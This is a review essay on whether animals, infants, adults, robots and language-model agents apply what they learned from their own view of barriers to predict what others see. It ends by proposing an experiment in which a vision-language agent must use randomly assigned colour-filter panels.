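The test by Kano and colleagues, in which an actor goes behind a barrier while an object moves, avoids some of these problems. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans. The barrier was a wheeled frame covered in white cloth. One group's cloth was see-through from close up and the other's was always opaque, but the two looked the same from a distance. The apes spent about five minutes with an experimenter who moved food and objects behind the barrier, and had a short reminder before the test.

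In the video, an ape-like character hid the object in front of the actor. Once the actor was behind the barrier, the character moved the object to a second box and then took it away. The actor came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds. The apes got juice wherever they looked, so they couldn't learn the answer from rewards, and they had never seen anyone act after being behind such a barrier.

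The design also deals with Heyes's objection to the infant study. After the actor last saw the object in one box, it was moved to the other and then removed. An ape that missed the removal should therefore look at the wrong box. The two groups also paid equal attention to the object's movements.

During the reach, only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box. Those that had found the barrier opaque spent more of their looking time on the box where the actor had last seen the object (P = 0.019), while those that had seen through it showed no preference. This difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.033), but the groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (P = 0.46). Correcting for two measures would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the difference in looking time would no longer be significant.

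Kano and colleagues had predicted the result for looking time, which has also given more consistent results than first looks in several studies of people. The result in their opaque condition also agrees with one of their earlier experiments, in which the actor left through a door. Apes in that experiment averaged 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means looking only at the box the actor should search. The eleven apes in the new opaque group who had never seen this version of the video averaged 0.52. This gives some independent support to the claim that apes anticipate a mistaken search, but the claim that their own experience of the barrier changes what they anticipate depends on one comparison among 30 apes.

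An ape could also anticipate a mistaken search without attributing a belief. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have described a simpler system that records where an individual last had an object in view. It would predict the actor's search correctly, but it couldn't represent a mistake about what an object is. Kano and colleagues therefore suggest testing apes with observers who have mistaken one object for another.

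### Ravens and peepholes

Ravens hide food and steal what other ravens have hidden. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested them without a visible observer, so the birds had no eyes or posture to respond to. Two rooms shared a wall with windows, and each window's cover had a two-centimetre peephole. Ravens first hid food in one room while another raven was in the next room, with the windows either open or covered. When the windows were open, they finished hiding each item sooner and returned less often to improve the hiding place.

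Each raven then learned to look through a peephole, watch a person hide cheese next door, and go in to find it. One of the ten birds was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. For the test, the team covered the windows, opened one peephole and played recorded raven calls and wing beats in the empty room next door. The nine ravens hid food faster than they had when a real raven was behind covered windows (P = 0.012), and made fewer improvements (P = 0.024). They did not differ significantly on either measure from ravens in full view of another bird.

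This experiment is better than the others at excluding cues from the observer, but it doesn't test whether the ravens' own experience made the difference. Every raven had looked through a peephole, so there were no inexperienced birds to compare them with. An open peephole also looks different from a closed one, so a raven might guard its food whenever there is an opening between it and a rival, even if it has never looked through one. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that the birds were afraid of the peepholes at first, which suggests the birds didn't see them as a familiar opening or barrier.

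Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, call the study a significant step forward but suggest that the ravens might have been reacting to a strange situation. This is hard to rule out because the team played recorded sounds only when a peephole was open, and used sounds from live birds when the covers were fully closed. Playing the recordings with both peepholes closed would have separated the effect of the peephole from that of the recordings. Bugnyar and colleagues answer that strange sounds should have made the ravens cautious in general, but that the birds kept hiding food and checking it by eye.

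Emery and Clayton also object that speed and revisits are not typical ways of protecting food, and that the team chose these measures after the fact. The second criticism seems too strong. The team selected measures that had differed between open and covered windows before the ravens learned about peepholes, so the peephole results could not have influenced the choice.

The ravens did not use the peephole's limited view. They hid an average of 1.78 items in the area visible through it and 2.78 outside it, which is not a significant difference (P = 0.297). If they had worked out what a rival could see, they would be expected to hide food out of its sight. They may only have registered that a rival could be watching. Emery and Clayton add that the peepholes were low enough for a raven to look through and perhaps notice that nobody was there.

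Their earlier experiment with scrub-jays did compare birds with different histories, and only jays that had stolen food moved their own food after another bird had watched them hide it. But the birds differed in their experience of stealing, not of how a barrier affects what they can see.

### Dogs and the memory check

An agent can fail a goggles test because it never learned what the barriers do or has forgotten which is which. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, checked for this before testing 32 pet dogs. They used a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. Each dog first looked into both tunnels from the side of the room where the experimenter would later sit. It then went to the other side, where it could see the tunnels but not the screens.

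For the memory check, the experimenter showed the dog food, disappeared behind the barriers and made chopping noises. A dog that wanted to watch her should have gone to the tunnel with the transparent screen. On the first trial, 23 of the 32 dogs went there first (p = 0.020). The team had excluded five other dogs that did not look through the transparent screen in either of two trials.

In the test, the experimenter looked at a bucket at the far end of one tunnel. The dogs looked first towards the side she was facing on 60% of trials, more often than chance. But they did so about equally often whether her tunnel had the transparent or the opaque screen (p = 0.715). The screen also had no significant effect on which bucket they went to first (p = 0.073). The data on the proportion of time they spent looking towards her side were about five times as probable if the screen made no difference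 as if it did. Analysing only the 23 dogs that had passed the memory check on the first trial gave the same overall result.

The memory check makes the dogs' failure more informative than the chimpanzees' failure with the masks. The dogs as a group could use what they had learned about the barriers to get a view for themselves, so it is less likely that they failed because they hadn't learned it. An agent that succeeds needs no separate memory check, because it couldn't use its experience of the barriers without remembering them.

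However, the check doesn't show that every dog remembered. If dogs that remembered always went to the transparent screen first and the others chose at random, then 23 out of 32 implies that about 44% remembered. About nine of the 23 correct choices would then have been luck. The confidence interval that Lonardo and colleagues report for this result is compatible with 6% to 72% of the dogs remembering. The true share could be higher, since a dog that remembered might still have explored the other tunnel first. With several memory trials per dog, researchers could identify the dogs that reliably knew the difference and test whether they took the experimenter's view into account.

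The dogs may also have had a good reason to ignore the screen. The experimenter had put out both buckets herself, so she knew there was one behind the opaque screen. A dog could reasonably treat her look in that direction as a hint.

Lonardo and colleagues then tested 60 other dogs in a competitive task. The experimenter forbade each dog to eat two treats, one at the end of each tunnel, then either hid behind a curtain between the tunnels or left the room. From behind the curtain, she could see only the treat behind the transparent screen. The dogs took longer to steal when she had stayed in the room (p < 0.001). But they did not prefer to steal the treat behind the opaque screen first, and her presence did not significantly affect which treat they stole first (p = 0.773).

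This second failure is harder to interpret. The team describes no memory check for this experiment, although terriers preferred the opaque tunnel whether or not the experimenter was there, which suggests that they remembered which tunnel was which. Dogs could steal both treats, and nothing happened to them if they took the visible one first, so they had little reason to choose carefully even if they knew what the experimenter could see.

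### Adults who could pass if asked

Human adults can work out what other people see, so testing them helps show what a negative result means. In Samson's task, people count dots more slowly when a pictured figure can see fewer dots than they can. In *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016) tested whether this delay depends on what the figure can see.

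In the first experiment, 43 adults tried two telescopes with clear lenses. Through one, they could see red dots on a wall. The other was part of an optical cloaking device that hid the dots but not the wall. They then counted dots in pictures of a figure looking through one telescope or the other. If they were tracking the figure's view, the usual delay should have appeared only with the ordinary telescope, because the figure could not see any dots through the other. The delay appeared with both, and the results were about four times as probable if the type of telescope made no difference as if it did. An arrow in place of the figure also produced a delay.

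Memory could again have been the problem, so Conway and colleagues asked participants how many dots the figure could see through each telescope. Only 21 of the 43 had both described the difference correctly at the start and answered all 12 questions correctly. Among those 21, the type of telescope still had no effect on the delay.

The second experiment used opaque and transparent goggles with mirrored lenses. The 57 participants tried on both kinds and were told what each did. The average delay was 49 milliseconds when the figure wore opaque goggles and 22 milliseconds when it wore transparent ones. If participants had been tracking the figure's view, the delay should have been longer with the transparent goggles. In a third experiment, the same people sometimes had to report how many dots the figure could see. The goggles affected how quickly they gave those answers, but not how quickly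 they answered about their own view. An earlier study of 18 people had found an effect on answers about their own view, but this larger experiment did not reproduce it.

The adults therefore knew what the goggles did and could use this knowledge when the task required it. Their failure is evidence against automatic perspective taking in this task, but not against an observer model. A dog or chimpanzee that follows a head turn regardless of the barrier might likewise have an ability that the test does not require, although researchers cannot check this by asking the animal.

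A clear lens leaves an unobstructed line from the eye to the wall, so the ordinary line-of-sight rule gives the same prediction for both telescopes. An agent that expected an observer to behave differently with each telescope would need more than that rule. It could still have learned a narrower one, such as "red dots have no effect on anyone using the green telescope".

### Comparing the successes and failures

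| Agents | Response | Did it follow their own experience? | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month-olds (Meltzoff and Brooks) | Following a head turn | Yes | A line-of-sight rule with barriers sorted by own experience |
| 18-month-olds (Senju's team) | Looking ahead to a search | Yes | Differences in attention, or chance with an unreliable measure |
| Chimpanzees (Karg and colleagues) | Following a head turn | No | An automatic response to head turns |
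| Chimpanzees (Karg and colleagues) | Stealing food | Yes, slightly | Rewards during the test, or a liking for the opaque lid |
| Apes (Kano and colleagues) | Looking ahead to a search | In looking time, not first looks | A line-of-sight rule with barriers sorted by own experience |
| Ravens (Bugnyar and colleagues) | Guarding hidden food | Not tested against inexperienced birds | A rule about openings, or a reaction to recorded sounds |
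| Dogs (Lonardo and colleagues) | Following a head turn | No | Many dogs may have forgotten, or taken the look as a hint |
| Dogs (Lonardo and colleagues) | Stealing food | No | Little reason to choose carefully |
| Adults (Conway and colleagues) | Counting dots from their own view | No | The task doesn't require the figure's view |

The positive results all fit a line-of-sight rule in which the agent has learned from its own experience which barriers block the line. The ravens may not even have needed to learn this. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that infants and apes can apply what they learn from their own perception to someone else than evidence that they represent what the other sees.

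Infants passed without competition and dogs failed with it, so competition doesn't separate the successes from the failures. Several of the failures involve a response that the observer's posture tends to trigger anyway, such as following a head turn. The 12-month-olds are an exception, because they normally follow a blindfolded adult's gaze but did so less after a cloth had blocked their own view. Species differences can't explain the whole pattern either. Of the 18 chimpanzees that showed a slight preference for the opaque box, 17 had also taken part in the mask experiment, where what they had learned about the masks made no detectable difference.

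## Experience projection in robots, neural networks and language-model agents

Researchers can't directly observe what a chimpanzee carries over from wearing a mask to seeing an experimenter wear one. A robot's designers know how its program makes this step, because they often wrote that part themselves. This makes the robot's success easy to explain, but limits what that success shows about learning.

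### Systems with the step built in

In *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (2020), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues gave humanoid robots a version of the blindfold test that Senju's team had used with infants. An agent robot saw an object in one of two places. The experimenters then put a blindfold between its camera and the object, had the robot turn around, or moved the object, and asked where the object was. A small neural network learned from 160 such trials to report either the object's location or that it was unseen. As with the infants, one group tried an opaque blindfold and the other a see-through one that looked the same. None of the robots saw another robot wear a blindfold.

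In the test, a second robot, the observer, watched a toy ladybird go into a yellow box. The experimenters then held a blindfold in front of the observer and moved the ladybird to a green box. When they asked where the ladybird was according to the observer, robots that had tried the opaque blindfold pointed to the yellow box, and robots that had tried the see-through one pointed to the green box. The robots answered correctly in all 20 repetitions.

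The design almost guaranteed this result. The network's input includes a "blindfold on" signal, which is active for the agent when a blindfold covers most of its camera's view, and for another robot when a blindfold covers that robot's face. Fixed connections send both cases through the same network. Once the network has learned that "blindfold on" means "unseen" for the agent, it will normally give the same output for the other robot. Repeating the test 20 times therefore adds little evidence beyond passing it once.

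After some extra practice, both groups of robots correctly inferred that the observer had seen the ladybird move when the blindfold was lying on a desk, so they were not just reacting to the presence of a blindfold. They also passed a version in which the observer turned around instead of wearing the blindfold. Two different cues therefore fed one internal state that represented what the observer saw, although this state controlled only one response, pointing.

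Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, built in the same step when they modelled the 12-month-olds of Meltzoff and Brooks. (Meltzoff was a co-author.) Their simulated agent practises turning its head and learns two functions:

$$a = \pi(g, x_i) + \text{noise} \qquad x_f = f(x_i, a) + \text{noise}$$

Here $g$ is the place the agent wants to look at, $x_i$ and $x_f$ are its head positions before and after the turn, and $a$ is the movement. To follow an adult's gaze, the agent runs the functions backwards. It works out the movement and then the place from the adult's two head positions, and turns its own head towards that place. This works only if the same functions describe the adult's head movements, which is an assumption built into the model.

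An agent that practises with an opaque blindfold learns a separate version of $\pi$, in which no movement brings any place into view. When it applies this version to a blindfolded adult, the adult's head turn gives it no information about $g$, so it has no reason to look anywhere in particular.

Chung and colleagues simulated 60 agents and gave 20 of them blindfold practice. They limited each agent to 15 training examples to imitate an infant's inexperience, and the pattern of scores matched the infants'. With more examples, however, the agents did the task almost perfectly, so the match to the infants' modest scores depends partly on that limit.

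This model does not represent what the adult sees. The agent infers that a blindfolded adult has no goal, although the adult may well want to look at something. In effect, the agent has learned that head turns mean nothing when anyone, itself included, is wearing a blindfold. The infants' gaze-following scores can therefore arise without an observer model.

Both systems show that a certain mechanism is enough to pass. The robots' network had only three neurons between its inputs and outputs, so the mechanism doesn't need to be large. But the robots' success is no evidence about whether ordinary training tends to produce such a mechanism, because they would have passed either way.

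A network can also learn about blocked views without any experience of its own. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) trained a network on overhead pictures of a small robot that drove to a green circle but stayed put if an obstacle hid the circle from it. The network predicted the robot's path with 98.5% success across four kinds of behaviour. It had learned how obstacles affect the robot's behaviour from pictures of the robot, and a goggles test has to prevent this kind of learning.

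### Networks trained on their own behaviour

Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, relied more on learning. Their agent searches an 11-by-11 grid for a target among three identical distractors, and can see the target only within a five-by-five window. A planner chooses the agent's moves and records how likely the target is to be in each place. A separate neural network learns to predict where a character is heading from its last few steps. The agent's own searches supply the training examples, and the planner's record supplies the beliefs the agent held during them, which no observer could get directly from another character's behaviour.

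The team then tested the network on characters whose planners considered fewer possibilities before each move. Some of these characters took up to four times as long to find the target. The table shows how accurate the network's predictions were, and how much the accuracy drops if the network isn't also trained to predict beliefs. Guessing would be 25% accurate.

| Possibilities the character considers | Accuracy (25 training maps) | Gain from learning beliefs | Accuracy (120 training maps) | Gain from learning beliefs |
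|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250, like the agent | 69.5% | 1.9 points | 71.5% | 1.0 point |
| 150 | 68.6% | 1.2 points | 70.9% | 0.6 points |
| 50 | 68.2% | 1.4 points | 70.1% | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 65.8% | 0.8 points | 68.5% | −0.1 points |

Accuracy fell by three to four points as the characters became less like the agent. With 120 maps, the gain from learning beliefs was significant only for characters that planned like the agent, although Bianco and Ognibene describe the gain as similar for all characters.

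In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024), Bianco, Rigato and colleagues also varied the characters' speed. Accuracy dropped for slower characters and stayed about the same for faster ones. They suggest that a slow character barely moves in the few steps the network sees, which gives the network less information. They conclude that an agent can predict an observer that does not closely resemble it.

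This is fair for planning and speed, but every character in these studies had the same five-by-five window as the agent. The network never had to predict a character whose field of view differed from the agent's, so the studies don't test whether it could apply a fact about the agent's own sight to another character. It also matters less than it seems that some of the training searches are the agent's own. The network receives them in the same format as the other characters' searches, so training on them is like training on any other character with the same planner. The advantage is that the agent has access to its own beliefs and can use them as labels.

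### A modular agent in the feeding contest

*Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (2025) comes closer to the question because its observer's view is sometimes blocked. Michelson and colleagues returned to Standoff, their feeding contest over two treats in five boxes, where ordinary networks had transferred poorly, and divided the agent into single-purpose modules. One set of modules computes which treats the agent sees, where it believes they are, and which box it should take. A matching set does the same for the opponent, which is the observer, and includes a module that detects when the opponent's view is blocked.

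They first wrote every module by hand, and this version chose the right box on every trial. They then replaced modules with small neural networks, trained only on whether the agent's final choice was correct. This shows which parts of the task a network can learn from limited experience. They used four training sets, each containing the one before.

| Training set | What it adds | What the data show about the opponent's view |
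|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trials without an opponent | Nothing |
| 2 | An opponent that saw everything | "It always sees" fits every trial |
| 3 | An opponent that never saw the larger treat, or saw neither | It sometimes misses things, but never ends up with a false belief |
| 4 | All other cases, including false beliefs | The full range |

For each combination, they trained 20 versions and kept the three that did best on held-out training data. Nearly all of those trained on the fourth set scored above 98%, so the networks could do the task. The difference appeared when networks trained on the smaller sets were tested on the cases that only the fourth set contains.

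The module that represents which treats the agent sees transferred almost perfectly, even when it was trained on trials without an opponent. The module for the agent's own beliefs reached 88%. The module for the opponent's view did worst, at 40% to 52%. Choosing a box at random would give 20%, but the rest of the agent was hand-written and correct, so the trained module may account for little of the improvement over chance.

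The poor transfer is again better evidence about the training sets than about how hard it is to judge what someone else can see. Michelson and colleagues see it as confirmation that this judgment is a core difficulty, but the calculation is easy. The module receives a signal showing whether the opponent's view is blocked at each of five moments, and only has to pass it on. As in the 2024 experiments, the first two training sets gave it no reason to learn this. The third gave it an incomplete reason to use the signal, because the opponent never saw a treat and then failed to see it move.

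They then tried to close the gap by making the two sets of modules share their learned settings. In one version, the shared modules learned from both the agent's and the opponent's side of the task. In the other, they learned only from the agent's own side and the agent then used them for the opponent, so this version used experience projection by construction. Neither version consistently transferred better than separate modules. Sharing did not improve the modules that perceive treats or form beliefs, and it improved the decision-making module only marginally.

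One reason may be that the agent always saw everything, so it had no experience of a blocked view to share. The team therefore hid parts of the agent's view at random during training, up to half the time. This helped the shared modules predict treats but didn't consistently help the others, and it sometimes kept the networks from fully learning the training trials.

The robots passed with a shared network, so sharing alone doesn't explain their success. Their training supplied the correct answer to "where is the object?" on every trial, while Michelson's networks learned only from the right choice of box. The robots also practised with the same kind of blindfold the observer would wear. In Standoff, the gaps in the agent's view came at random rather than from a wall it could later recognise in front of the opponent. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive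 Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) lists swapping roles with the opponent as another approach. That would be more like wearing the goggles, since the agent would sit where the wall blocks its view, but the abstract gives no result for it.

### The missing test of language-model agents

Agents built on language models differ from all of these systems because nobody designed the step from their own experience to another agent's, and their training data contain a great deal of text about seeing. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes projection a principle for machines, which should use their own thinking process to simulate another agent when they have no evidence about it. But a few literature searches for 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text)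 learns what a barrier does by looking through it and must then apply this to another agent, though these searches can't rule one out.

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest study, and it covers the first half of the experience-projection task. It put vision-language agents in a simulated room with an unlabelled mirror, where each agent had to discover the colour of its own body and go to the matching cube. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90.5% of runs and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71.4%, but Mistral's small Ministral 3 14B did so in only 9.5%. Google's Gemma 4 26B had the mirror in view in every run but chose correctly in only 57.1%. These figures are consistent with just 21 runs per model. They suggest that stronger models can learn a fact about themselves from their own view and act on it, but the experiment did not require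 them to apply that fact to anyone else.

Other experiments cover the second half, but with barriers and viewpoints whose effects a model already knows from training. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what a monkey sees on a card by imagining the card turned through 180 degrees. In the director task, a person across a table gives instructions about a set of objects but can't see some of them because of an opaque partition. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which are now old, lost some accuracy when they had to allow for hidden objects and more when they had to reverse left and right. When a task required both, they did little better than chance. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) describes a typical error, in which a model asked about someone else's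 view gives its own.

### A proposed test with two filters

The following proposed design, which no one appears to have run, combines the two halves. It assigns each barrier its effect at random after training, so the model can't have learned from its training data which barrier does what.

A vision-language agent moves around a simulated room that contains two grey panels, one marked with a triangle and the other with a square. When the agent looks through a panel, the software filters the agent's image. One filter removes everything red and the other removes everything blue. A coin toss decides which panel gets which filter.

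Two coloured panels have an advantage over one opaque panel and one clear one because an observer behind either colour has the same line of sight to a red box as to a blue one. The agent therefore can't tell the boxes apart with a rule about unobstructed lines. Neither panel is darker or more of a nuisance, so the agent has no reason to avoid one more than the other. The agent also doesn't have to reverse left and right, which would add a difficulty unrelated to the panels.

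1. **Exploration.** The agent looks through each panel several times at red and blue cups. Nobody else is present, no text describes the filters, and the agent has nothing to pick up, so it can't learn a rule about what people get done behind a panel.
2. **Memory check.** The agent has to find out whether a cup of a given colour is in a closed room that it can see only through the panels. It chooses which panel to use first. An agent that guesses would choose correctly in at least nine of ten trials only about 1% of the time, which makes this stricter than the check with the dogs.
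3. **Test.** A competitor stands behind one panel, facing a red box and a blue box that hold equal amounts of food. It will take any food it can see and will get there first. The agent stands to one side, where it sees both boxes, and must choose before the competitor moves. It should take the box that the panel hides from the competitor. It makes one choice and doesn't learn the outcome.
4. **Swapped labels.** The experimenter clears the agent's memory, exchanges the filters and starts again from the beginning.

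Ten coin tosses, each followed by a swapped run, give 20 choices, all of them first trials. An agent with a fixed assumption about triangles and squares would get exactly ten right. An agent that guesses would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, and an agent that succeeds on 85% of choices would get 15 or more right about 93% of the time.

Three more conditions would help explain the score. In one, a crate on rails replaces the competitor and rolls to either box at random. The crate can't see, so the panel should make no difference to the agent's choice.

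In another, a fresh copy of the model never looks through the panels and instead reads a sentence such as "When you look through the triangle panel, red things disappear." The sentence must describe only the agent's own view. A prompt used in *CARD* (2026) also tells the model what the other character can perceive, which would supply the inference being tested here.

In the last condition, the competitor sees both boxes before it goes behind the panel, so it knows about both even though it can no longer see one of them. An agent that represents what the competitor knows should have no preference, but an agent that has learned that nobody behind the triangle panel reacts to red things should still take the red box.

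| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The agent fails the memory check | It hasn't learned or can't use the filters' effects, so its choices against the competitor reveal nothing about projection |
| It passes the memory check but guesses against the competitor, and succeeds when it reads the effect in words | It can apply a stated fact about its own view to someone else, but doesn't do so with what it has seen for itself |
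| It passes the memory check but guesses in both conditions | The problem isn't specific to learning by looking. It may not take the competitor's view into account, or may not understand the contest |
| It succeeds with one assignment of filters and fails after the swap | It has a fixed assumption about the marks |
| It makes the same choices for the crate as for the competitor | It is responding to the panel, whoever or whatever is behind it |
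| It succeeds with both assignments and has no preference with the crate | It has applied what it learned from its own views to an observer, though perhaps through a narrow rule |
| It also has no preference when the competitor saw both boxes earlier | Its choices depend on what the competitor knows, which the narrow rule can't explain |

The last result would be the best evidence for an observer model, but it would still come from one kind of choice. An experimenter could extend the test by turning the competitor into a partner who wants both boxes and has time for only one hint. The agent should point out the box that the panel hides. If the same agent avoided competing for the visible box and gave useful hints about the hidden one, a single state would be guiding two opposite responses to the observer's view.

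A failure with the crate would need careful interpretation, because a language model might suspect a trick or treat anything that moves towards food as an animal. Asking the model afterwards whether the crate could see would help identify these cases.

### What counts as a model's own experience

The proposed test assumes that an agent can have perceptual experience of its own. The images it receives while acting qualify, because they change when it moves and show the scene from its position. The many photographs it was trained on don't, because other people took them in other places and nothing links them to where the agent is now or what it has just done. If the effect of a panel appears only in the images the agent receives while acting, the agent can have learned it only from its own view.

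This standard is functional and doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Ziliotto and colleagues take the same approach to self-recognition, asking whether an agent can use its reflection to guide its actions and leaving aside whether it is self-aware. Their results also show why an agent's statements about itself are poor evidence. In 62% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named its own colour before the mirror had come into view.

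The animal and infant tests measure whether information from the subject's own view affects what it expects of someone else, and a program can pass or fail them just as an ape can. Someone could object that an agent without conscious sight has no experience to project, so passing would show only that it had moved information from one place to another, but the tests don't measure conscious sight in animals or infants either.

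Written memory poses a harder problem. In the mirror experiment, each agent wrote a summary after every step and carried it forward as text. In the filter test, an agent that works this way might look through the triangle panel, write "red things disappear behind the triangle" and make its later choice from that sentence. It would then be in nearly the same position as the copy that had read about the effect. Only the agent that looked through the panel would have had to discover the effect, but both would apply it to the competitor in the same way.

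An experimenter could keep the original images available and forbid notes during exploration. The experimenter could also give some agents a false sentence about the panels after they have looked through them, as Ziliotto and colleagues did with body colour. An agent whose choices follow the sentence relies on what it has read, even if what it saw would have been enough.

For a model that handles only text, seeing is almost the same as being told, because "you see nothing" and "she sees nothing" both reach it as text. But such a model can still have its own access to information. Suppose an agent can open files with two programs, one of which silently leaves out lines containing numbers. The agent could discover this by using both programs on files it already knows, and then have to judge what a colleague has learned from a report opened with one of them. This would test whether the agent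 projects its own access to information, without involving sight.

The agent must also notice when it lacks access to something before it can expect others to lack access in the same situation. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests something similar by including conditions in which the model doesn't know what others in the room may know. As its title indicates, the models had selective deficits in modelling themselves. A memory check would catch an agent that didn't notice that a panel had hidden something.

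### Whether reasoning aloud is projection

A language model in the filter test might write: "The red cup vanished when I looked through the triangle panel. The competitor is behind that panel. A panel affects everyone's view in the same way, so the competitor can't see the red box." Only the first sentence comes from the model's own perception, while the general claim about panels comes from training.

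Psychologists have two accounts of how people understand each other. In simulation theory, people imagine being in the other person's position and use their own mental processes to predict what the other will think or do. In theory theory, they reason from general beliefs about how minds work. The written argument looks like theory theory, so someone who holds that projection requires simulation would say that the model reasoned its way to the answer without projecting.

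Experience projection, as defined earlier, only requires the agent to use something it perceived for itself, not to run a simulation. The agent can't reach the right answer without the fact about the red cup. It uses general knowledge of sight to connect that fact to the competitor, but this knowledge can't replace the fact, because the coin toss determined which panel hides red. The argument therefore counts as projection if it actually led to the choice. It would not count if the agent had read the panel's effect in a description, even if the rest of its reasoning were the same.

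An experimenter can test whether the model's written argument led to its choice. The experimenter could change "the red cup vanished" to "the blue cup vanished" in the finished reasoning and let the model continue. If the choice changes too, it depends on that sentence. If it doesn't, the model is reaching its choice some other way, perhaps directly from the images, and the written argument is a poor guide to how it decided.

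Reasoning aloud also depends on what the experimenter asks. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) cites an earlier version of the director task in which nine models made the correct move 12.0% of the time on average. When the experimenters first asked which blocks the director could see, the average rose to 59.3%. The models could evidently use the director's view better than their unprompted choices suggested. But by asking, the experimenters also revealed that the director's view mattered, which models should have to work out for themselves in a test of observer modelling.

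The filter test should therefore ask the model for a choice without mentioning what the competitor can see, and ask separate copies of the model what the competitor can see. If the model succeeds only when asked that question, it would resemble the adults in the dot-counting task, who used what they knew about the goggles only when asked what the figure saw. Such a model could project its experience when prompted, but an experimenter would have no reason to expect it to do so unprompted.
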